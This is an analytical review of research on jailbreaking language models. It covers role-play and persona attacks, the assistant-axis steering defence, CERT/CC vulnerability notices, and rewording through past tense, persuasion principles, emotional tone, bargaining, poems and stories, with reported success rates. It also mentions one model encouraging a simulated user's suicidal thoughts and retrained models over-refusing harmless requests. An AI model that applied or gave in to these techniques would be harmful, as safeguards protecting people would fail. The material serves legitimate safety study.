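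Later results on the effect of model size are mixed. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests reworded in various emotional tones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 74% on the smallest model to 7% on the largest. In the Llama family, it was 19.5% on a model with 8 billion parameters and 63% on one with 70 billion, though the two came from different releases and may have had different safety training. Old templates had very low success rates on Anthropic's 2026 models, but those results don't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic did much more than make its models larger.

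The claim that scale alone is not enough has held up, but the suggestion that larger models become easier to jailbreak has not held up as a general rule. A successful jailbreak of a more capable model does give the attacker more. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, jailbreaking reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but that of the much stronger Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%.

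### The detective and the police car

The publisher's chatbot from the first section can fail in both ways. The request to play the detective talking to a grandchild creates competing objectives. The chatbot has learned to follow instructions and stay in character, and it was trained on thousands of detective stories in which the detective names the murderer at the end. Both push it towards the answer, and only the publisher's rule pushes the other way.

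The question about who leaves in a police car is an example of mismatched generalisation. It involves no role and no special instruction. The publisher trained the chatbot on questions about murderers and endings, but perhaps on none about police cars. The chatbot can still interpret the question, and may answer it because nothing in its training marked it as a spoiler.

The division is less tidy than these examples suggest. The detective's bedtime story may also work because the publisher never trained the chatbot on bedtime stories. To test this, the publisher could add many refused role-play requests to the training, along with harmless ones, such as asking the detective to describe a favourite hat. If the chatbot then kept the secret and still talked about the hat, the original problem was probably a gap in the training. If it could keep the secret only by refusing to play the detective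 at all, as Claude v1.3 seemed to do, the conflict between objectives would look more serious.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these two explanations a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons why safeguards fail are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time may succeed together: the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

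### The polite assistant as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer a rival account that starts from pretraining. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they argue that a chatbot is always playing a character. A base model learns to continue text that includes novels, screenplays and interviews, with all sorts of people in them. To make a chatbot, the developer puts a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. The user's messages are also in that text, so they can change the character the model is playing, whether or not the user intends it.

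Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character at the start. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot answers without having chosen an object. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the conversation so far leaves a range of characters possible, and each new message narrows or shifts that range.

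On this view, a jailbreak shows that the model can produce unpleasant characters, but it doesn't reveal a true self behind the polite one. Shanahan and colleagues call it "role-play all the way down". Their account is about base models, and they say it is unclear how far it applies after reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation when applying the account to jailbreaks, since every chatbot discussed here has been trained beyond the base model.

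Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to trained chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their best evidence comes from experiments that did not involve jailbreaking, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The models then also expressed a wish to harm people. This broad change did not occur when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The same code suggests a malicious character when the model writes it unasked and an obedient one when the user requests it.

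### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship programme. The team listed 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five descriptions of each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a vector, or long list of numbers, for each role.

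The main difference among the vectors was similar in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and analysts at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The models' default behaviour was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average vector for default answers minus the average for the roles. They also found a similar pattern in a base model, which suggests that later training placed the assistant among existing characters.

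They then tried jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to agree to a harmful request. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the assistant end, harmful answers became much less common. The models usually still responded, but redirected the answer to something harmless.

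A constant push can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a method that intervenes only when needed, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction of the assistant axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along that direction, and τ is the floor for that value. If the floor is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula raises it by 2, to the floor. Lu and colleagues set the floor near the typical value for the default assistant and applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

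Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Changing the model's position on the axis changed its answers, which is good evidence that the position helps to cause the harmful ones. Capping is less impressive as a defence, because a 60% reduction from a starting rate of 65% to 88% still leaves harmful answers to 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues also picked the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests that they report, so the result might be somewhat worse on new attacks.

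Models also moved away from the assistant end without any attack. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in emotional, therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

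Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful one. The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

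### A story in the vulnerability database

In 2025, CERT/CC began to list role-play jailbreaks in its catalogue of software flaws. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, with sponsorship from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its January notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit" that centred on a period in history. On 25 April it published a broader notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One of the two jailbreaks, "Inception", placed a fictional scenario inside another. The notice lists eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI.

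Almost the same wording had worked on all eight, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. That inference is reasonable, since the developers train their models on similar kinds of text with similar methods. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that a determined attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malware.

CERT/CC's notice gives a confusing account of the vendors' replies. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it printed a statement only from DeepSeek. It recorded that it had received none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and it included no entry for Microsoft. DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example, so nothing had leaked. It called the attack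 a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same notice lists it among the affected services.

Part of the trouble is that the form was designed for ordinary software flaws. Someone who finds such a flaw reports it, the coordinator tells the vendor privately, and a numbered public notice follows, ideally once there is a fix. Users can then check whether they have the faulty version and install the new one. CERT/CC followed much of this procedure. It notified most of the vendors on 6 March, seven weeks before publication, and issued the notice in its machine-readable format for security software.

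But there was no faulty line of code to replace. A developer can block the known wording or train the model further, but a different story might still work. The notice gives no success rates or model versions, so a reader could not tell how reliably the jailbreak worked or whether it still affected later models. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the notice on Inception, also wrote another whose disclaimer says that these documents mainly identify vendors, not specific products, and that the format supports only "affected" and "not affected" as a status. Neither label fits very well when a jailbreak works on, say, one attempt in five.

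Filing the story was still useful because it gave eight competing companies a shared name and reference number for the problem and put the report in front of security teams who might not follow jailbreaking forums. DeepSeek's objection is mostly about how to classify the problem, since the company also promised to keep improving its model's protections.

### Where the explanations disagree

If role-play works mainly because of mismatched generalisation, its success should depend on how unfamiliar the request is. A famous prompt should stop working once developers train against it, and a sufficiently different version should work again. The history of DAN fits this well. The choice between equally unfamiliar characters should matter little. For example, a reader trying to get the ending of the detective novel should do as well with a butler sworn to secrecy as with a gossiping cook.

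The other two accounts predict that the cook would do better. Following the instruction to stay in character as the butler also means keeping the secret, so the objectives hardly compete. In the character account, a discreet butler would not tell. The difference between the angel and the demon supports both accounts over mismatched generalisation alone.

It is harder to separate competing objectives from the character account. If the model complies because it was told to play a part, withdrawing that instruction should restore its refusals immediately, but if the conversation has moved the model away from its usual character, some of the effect might remain. The two-turn test by Lu and colleagues cannot settle this, because the role description was still in the system prompt when the harmful question was asked. The drift in emotional conversations is better evidence for the character account,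 since nobody had told the model to play anyone. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) addresses the question more directly by varying the persona, the scenario and the added instructions separately.

The character account does not easily explain the grandmother prompt. A kind old woman is not an obvious person to recite dangerous information, so the account works only if the user's story makes her one. The competing-objectives account does not depend on this, because the user has asked for a recital and the model has learned to do what users ask.

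Ciphers and nonsense strings are even harder for Marks and colleagues' account to explain. A request in Base64 doesn't invite the model to become anyone else, yet it worked on Claude v1.3 when almost all role-play failed. Mismatched generalisation explains this easily. Marks and colleagues concede that nonsense strings found by automated search are in tension with their account. They suggest that such strings exploit bugs in how the model portrays the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk would change how a character behaves. That may be right, but if any jailbreak without a new character can count as a bug, these attacks can't be used to test the account.

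The accounts also point to different fixes. Mismatched generalisation calls for safety training on many more kinds of input. Wei and colleagues suggest that resolving competing objectives may require building human values into pretraining, while Lu and colleagues want developers to anchor the model more firmly to its usual character. Anchoring should help against DAN and perhaps in long emotional conversations, but the character account gives little reason to expect it to stop a coded request that the model answers in its usual polite character.

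## Rewording a request: tense, persuasion and tone

Rewording a request can be enough to jailbreak a model, without an invented character or a cipher. In several experiments since 2024, researchers have only changed the tense of a request, added a reason to agree, or altered its tone. This may work because safety training covered too few ways of asking, which is mismatched generalisation again, or because models learned from human text to give in to the kinds of pressure that work on people.

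### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each as a question about the past. In the detective novel example, "Who is the murderer?" might become "Who turned out to be the murderer?" They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged that at least one response was a harmful answer to the original request. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

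| Model | Plain request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

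The extra tries explain only a small part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense try succeeded for 57% of the requests. If a plain request succeeds 1% of the time, 20 tries at each request would succeed at least once for at most about 18% of them. With Llama 3 70B as judge instead of GPT-4, the past-tense figures were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well below those with GPT-4 as judge but still far above the plain rate.

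R2D2's developers had trained it to withstand nonsense strings found by automated search, but it had almost no resistance to a change of tense. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, with nonsense strings developed on another model working on only 1% of the requests by the Llama judge's count. A model that resists a complicated attack can evidently still fail against a simple one.

Rewording requests in the past tense worked almost every time when they were about hacking, fraud or economic harm. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain more conspicuous words. It was also less effective when the request was for something very specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

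OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did little better by this count. Summaries of their reasoning often included a note that a question might be harmful, but the models then answered it as a question about history. However, their answers were less useful to an attacker, and sometimes gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked, on average, 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

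All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison between tenses is still informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the future tense worked less well: safety training may cover more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which would mean they were responding to what the tense implies about the person asking.

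### Training on the missing tense

To see whether more examples would help, Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero.

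The retrained models also refused harmless requests more often. On a set of 100 borderline but harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 3% for the original model to 6% with the 2% mix, 22% with the 5% mix, and 61% when refusals made up 30% of the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off.

This is good evidence for a coverage gap, because a few hundred examples were enough and the model applied what it had learned to requests outside its new training set. It isn't conclusive, because a developer can probably train a model to refuse any recognisable form of request, whatever made that form effective. The researchers report the retrained models' results only for the present and past tenses, so we don't know whether the training helped with other rewordings.

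Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier research finding that refusals carry over fairly well to other languages, yet refusals need separate training for another tense. They hypothesize that a model represents the same idea similarly in English and French, but has to represent "how do people" and "how did people" differently because they mean different things. If so, the requests a model treats as the same may not be the ones its developer considers the same.

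### Forty ways to persuade

Persuasive rewording gives the model a reason to agree to a request, rather than only changing its grammar. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including expert endorsement, compliments, threats and false promises. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a named technique. They first tested GPT-3.5 with 42 requests from 14 areas of risk. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

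Zeng and colleagues then trained the rewriter on prompts that had worked and applied one technique after another. Within ten trials, this method succeeded more than 92% of the time on each of Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That was an important result in early 2024, because the prompts were readable and needed no mathematical search. But the repeated trials and the specially trained rewriter contributed to the 92%, along with the persuasion. The list of persuasion techniques is also broad. It includes storytelling and misrepresentation, and they count the grandmother prompt, usually considered role-play, as an emotional appeal.

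### The Wharton experiments

A cleaner test compares two prompts that differ mainly in the persuasive element. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Call Me A Jerk* for seven principles of human persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. The persuasive element might be a reference to an expert (authority), prior agreement to a smaller request (commitment), praise for the model (liking), a favour to it (reciprocity), a time limit (scarcity), a claim that others comply (social proof) or an appeal to a shared identity (unity).

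The researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and version. Compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The two requests were mild ones, to call the user a jerk and to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell from about 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations, because in the rest the model already nearly always complied or nearly always refused.

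The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used more serious requests and newer models. The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances, including an opiate, a steroid and a chemical used in making drugs. They tested seven persuasion principles, with two versions of the request for each, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

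The table gives compliance in percent, with the control prompt first and the persuasive prompt second.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100 | 0.7 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
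| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
| All seven | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 51.3 |

In 2025, GPT-4o mini answered the lidocaine question between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time before the researchers added any persuasion. Each principle had its own control prompt, and the supposedly neutral differences between these prompts affected the response rate more than most of the principles did. In the liking test, the control rate was already so high that flattery had no room to raise it. It is therefore risky to attribute all of any one increase to the principle being tested, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

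The evidence for a general effect is stronger. In 2026, all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. If accidents of wording alone had caused the differences, some should have been decreases.

The 16-point increase in the 2026 study applies to borderline requests, because the team chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. Persuasion might have much less effect on requests that a model always refuses. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the 51.3% also includes partial answers, which left out details such as exact temperatures or measurements.

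Commitment also changes more than the wording, because the model first answers an easier question about a related substance and that answer stays in the conversation. A reader of the detective novel could similarly start by getting the chatbot to reveal the ending of the author's previous book. Without commitment, the average increase in 2026 was about 12 points. Some of the other prompts set a small scene in both versions and changed only who was asking, so they also contained some narrative.

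Newer models are harder to persuade, at least with obvious tactics. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, and that they had to make some of the cues less obvious. The effect of persuasion fell from 39 points to 16, but better models alone can't explain the drop, because the requests and the scoring also changed.

### Eleven tones of voice

Panda and Rai changed the tone without adding an argument. They took 512 harmful requests from three public datasets and put them into eleven styles, such as fearful, curious, polite and threatening. One version used fixed templates, and GPT-4.1 wrote a more natural one. Sixteen models answered, always choosing the most probable token, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

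Llama 3.2 3B, a small downloadable model, had the largest increase. On the 200 requests from HarmBench, one of the three sets, its rate of harmful answers rose from 7% for plain requests to 64.5% for the natural rewrites. The rate rose from 9% to 28% for GPT-4o mini, and from 14% to 28.5% for Grok 4. The average rate across all sixteen models rose from 10.4% to 36.1%.

Those increases almost certainly compare eleven attempts at each request with one. Panda and Rai report each style separately, and on HarmBench the most successful style reached only 13.8% across the models. An average of 36.1% is possible only if a request counted as a success when any of its eleven versions worked. Repeating a plain request would not have helped at these settings, so the rewording did create the extra chances. But many of them might also have come from eleven neutral paraphrases, which the comparison didn't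 include.

The effects of single styles are much smaller than an increase of 57 points. If both sets of figures use the same denominator, curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) requests succeeded slightly more often than plain ones on HarmBench, and the other eight styles succeeded less often. Angry, scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive requests stayed below 5%. A gentle tone seems to make a request slightly more likely to succeed, while hostility seems to make it less likely.

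As a remedy, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each input in a neutral style before the target model received it. On HarmBench, the average rate fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the rate for plain requests, which is roughly what one would expect if rewriting removes the tone and leaves the request intact. The rewriting may also have made the eleven versions nearly identical, which would give the attacker fewer distinct tries. It doesn't help when a model already answers the plain request. Command R+ still gave harmful answers to 26% of the neutral versions, compared with 25.5% of the originals.

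### Refusing often and refusing reliably

A developer might hope that a model that refuses more plain requests will also be harder to talk round. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found essentially no relationship between the two across ten models. They used 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, in three languages. Whenever a model refused, a program tried to get the same help by altering the request, with at most 64 tries. Their measure was

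conditional success rate = refused requests later answered ÷ all refused requests

This rate was 74.5% in English for the Chinese-developed models, several of which refused very often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused fairly often and were much more resistant.

A refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to robustness, but the conditional rate can also mislead. Suppose one publisher's chatbot refuses 90 of 100 plain questions about the ending, then answers 67 of those 90 when they are reworded. A second refuses only 40 and later answers 4 of those. Their conditional rates are 74% and 10%, so the second looks far safer. But a persistent reader gets 77 answers from the first and 64 from the second, because the second answered 60 when first asked.

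The conditional rate also covers different requests for each model. A very strict model refuses many borderline requests, which may be easier to recover than the serious ones that every model refuses. Liu and colleagues call their attack results preliminary, and ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Their program also used personas, translation and obfuscation, so it tested more than ordinary paraphrase.

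### Asking for less, or for something else

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried a bargaining tactic that works on people, in which the requester asks for too much, accepts the refusal, and then asks for what they wanted. In the original 1975 experiment, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan wrote 60 mild requests, each asking for an opinion on which of a group of real institutions deserved some criticism. Each had an excessive version that asked for a ranking of the whole group, stated as objective fact, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Nine models received each mild request ten times directly and ten times after the excessive one.

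The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the direct requests and 65.8% of those that followed the excessive one. Three other Anthropic models also complied more often after the excessive request. But Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate falling from 24.7% to 1.7%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change.

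On requests that the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, bargaining gave no model a significant gain, and Opus 5 did worse than when asked directly. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 such requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

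This counts against the view that refusal merely follows topic words, since a model that reacted only to the topic should have refused many of the explanations too. Similarly, a publisher's chatbot that was well trained to avoid spoilers would refuse to name a novel's murderer but would explain how detective writers hide one, even though both requests involve murderers and endings.

However, all 265 cases were borderline. The models had already answered each original request at least once, and none came from the benchmarks' most harmful group. The rewriting also changed what the user would get, so it wasn't a jailbreak. Jordan points out that the experiment lacked a control paraphrase that kept the request for usable material. Without one, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new purpose rather than the new wording.

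Subject matter still affects whether models refuse. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models lawful, peaceful political requests and changed only the cities and the government mentioned. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests when they concerned China, 24.0% when they concerned another country and 28.5% when the places were fictional. The activity was the same each time, so those models were responding to the location as well as the activity.

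Jordan's result may also help explain why the past tense was so effective. A question about how people once did something looks like a request for an explanation, which models usually give. For some topics, a full explanation contains everything that instructions would, but an account of how people wrote propaganda isn't itself a piece of propaganda. This fits the finding that the past tense worked well for general knowledge and badly for specific pieces of writing. A model may decide whether to answer based on the kind of answer the question seems to call for, without checking whether its own answer would be harmful.

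### Missing examples or learned manners

The past-tense study is the best evidence for a coverage gap. The rewording applies no pressure and gives no reason to comply, yet it worked on every model tested, and a small number of examples fixed one of them. The huge differences in compliance between the Wharton team's control prompts also fit this explanation, since incidental wording should not take a model trained thoroughly on the lidocaine question from almost never answering to almost always answering.

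The best evidence for social compliance is that all seven persuasion principles raised compliance on all three models in 2026. Meincke and colleagues propose that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts, return favours and go along with their own group. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which may strengthen the habit. The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. The advantage of gentle tones over hostile ones fits their proposal, but a coverage gap could also explain it if the harmful requests in safety training tend to sound hostile.

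Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. That is what one would expect if the model had learned the habit from text about people. They gave no figures, though, and an earlier result fits their claim less well. In the 2025 insult test, Meincke and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that either 8% or 92% of other language models had complied. The higher number raised compliance from 90.4% to 95.8%, a small effect.

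Jordan's results don't fit any simple version of social compliance. All nine models learned from human text, yet a tactic that works on people helped with four of them and backfired on three. Models that agreed to one thing also didn't generally agree to the next. When they first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject, compliance with the small request fell for all nine, by 17.8 points on average. The strong effect of commitment in the Wharton experiments may therefore depend on the first answer being very close to the forbidden one, so that the model is continuing what it has just done.

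Both explanations can be right, because a learned habit of deferring to experts does no harm where safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests that invoke them. A useful experiment would train a model to refuse such requests, then test it with flattery and time pressure. If it resisted those too, it would have learned to resist pressure in general. Otherwise, the developer would have to train against each kind of persuasion separately, much as Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to add past-tense examples to the training data.

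## Requests written as poems and folktales

Rewriting a request as a poem changes it more than changing its tense or tone does. A poem replaces plain words with images, and hardly anyone uses verse to ask for something dangerous. In November 2025, Icaro Lab, a research group at the Italian company DEXAI, reported that verse got past the safety training of most leading models. In January 2026, the lab reported a higher success rate with short stories.

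### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each used imagery to express a harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulating people, or ways for an AI system to escape human control. In the detective novel example, a reader might ask in rhyming couplets whose muddy gloves hang by the greenhouse door, instead of asking who the murderer is.

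The team sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers, with no follow-up messages. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem and GPT-5 nano to none. Two of the poems about cyberattacks worked on 84% of the models, while one about psychological abuse worked on 24%.

For a larger test, the researchers took 1,200 harmful requests in English from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. They had the model DeepSeek R1 turn each one into verse, using one fixed instruction and five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. They threw out the conversions that had strayed from the original subject (under 1%). Then they sent both versions of each request to the 25 models and collected about 60,000 answers. The attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse.

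The second result is more informative because it has a baseline and covers sixty times as many requests. The increase varied widely by developer, at 62.15 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but only 3.12 for Anthropic's. The rate rose in all twelve of the benchmark's subject areas, most for privacy (from 8.07% to 52.78%) and least for sexual content (from 11.90% to 36.54%).

The word "universal" in the title is too strong if it means that verse makes every model less safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.27% of the requests in prose and 0.60% of the requests in verse.

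Bisconti and colleagues think that poetry works through mismatched generalisation, since models see a lot of verse in pretraining and probably very little in safety training. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that a poem's improbable wording moves a request to where refusals are weak. The explanation is plausible, but the poetry study did not test it. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that the cause was not entirely clear, and in 2026 members of the lab broke the poems down to look for the cause.

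### Three judges and a human check

Three judge models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, labelled each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. All three were among the 25 models tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. DeepSeek R1 had also written the verse. Majority voting limits the effect of one lenient judge, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all three make.

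Five people checked the judges by labeling 600 of the answers, producing 2,100 labels in total. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the people and the judges but give no figure, so readers cannot estimate how many safe answers the judges flagged as harmful or how many harmful ones they missed.

Even so, ordinary judging errors are unlikely to have created the gap between prose and verse. Under the formula in the first section, if a judge makes errors at the same rates on both kinds of answer, the reported gap is

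(TPR − FPR) × the true gap

Such a judge makes the gap look smaller than it is, because TPR − FPR can't be more than 1. If there were no real gap, the judges would have to mark answers to poems as unsafe far more readily than answers to prose to produce a gap of 35 points. That is possible, because a reply to a poem can be hard to classify, and the published human check doesn't rule it out.

The definition of "unsafe" is a separate problem because it includes "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as well as instructions, technical details and advice that makes harm easier. Suppose the publisher's chatbot answers the rhyming reader with "What a delightful riddle, of course I'll tell you whose gloves they are!" and then describes the greenhouse. A judge could mark this answer as a success for the attacker even though it doesn't reveal the murderer. The same definition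 applied to prose, so it does not explain the gap by itself, but it makes 43% a poor estimate of how often the models gave real help.

Bisconti and colleagues say that their labelling was conservative and that the true rates are probably higher. Their main evidence is that they found a lower rate for the plain AILuminate requests than MLCommons did (8.08% against 20.11%). But the two figures come from different evaluation systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of how strict either system is.

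### Forty tales

In the second study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) placed harmful material inside short science-fiction stories and asked models for a literary analysis. They wrote 40 stories by hand and tested them on the same 25 models and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate was 71.3%, and 20 of the 26 models gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

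The table compares the two studies by developer. The column for the handwritten poems averages the scores of each developer's models.

| Developer | 1,200 requests, prose | Same requests, verse | 20 handwritten poems | 40 tales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
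| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70.0% | 91.2% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62.0% | 71.3% |

The same three developers' models did best in every test of literary prompts, though their lead was much smaller on the folktales. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always responded safely to the automatically generated poems but gave unsafe answers to about half of the folktales.

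The tales' success rate also varied by subject. It was 95.0% for manipulation, 89.7% for cyberattacks, 51.5% for weapons and 46.15% for loss of control. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models harder on weapons, and that advice on manipulating people fits easily into a story. For the handwritten poems, the published scores average 78% for cyberattacks, 68% for loss of control, 53% for weapons and 44% for manipulation. Since manipulation ranked first with tales but last with poems, these figures can't reflect only how well models guard each subject. Only three of the poems concerned manipulation, and the choice of individual requests probably mattered a lot.

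The rise from 62% for poems to 71.3% for tales doesn't show that tales are the stronger attack, because the two studies used different requests. The second study also dropped the clause about compliant engagement from its definition of "unsafe", which should have made success harder and so counts in the tales' favour. But that study gives no success rate for the same requests in plain form, so it's impossible to say how much the stories added.

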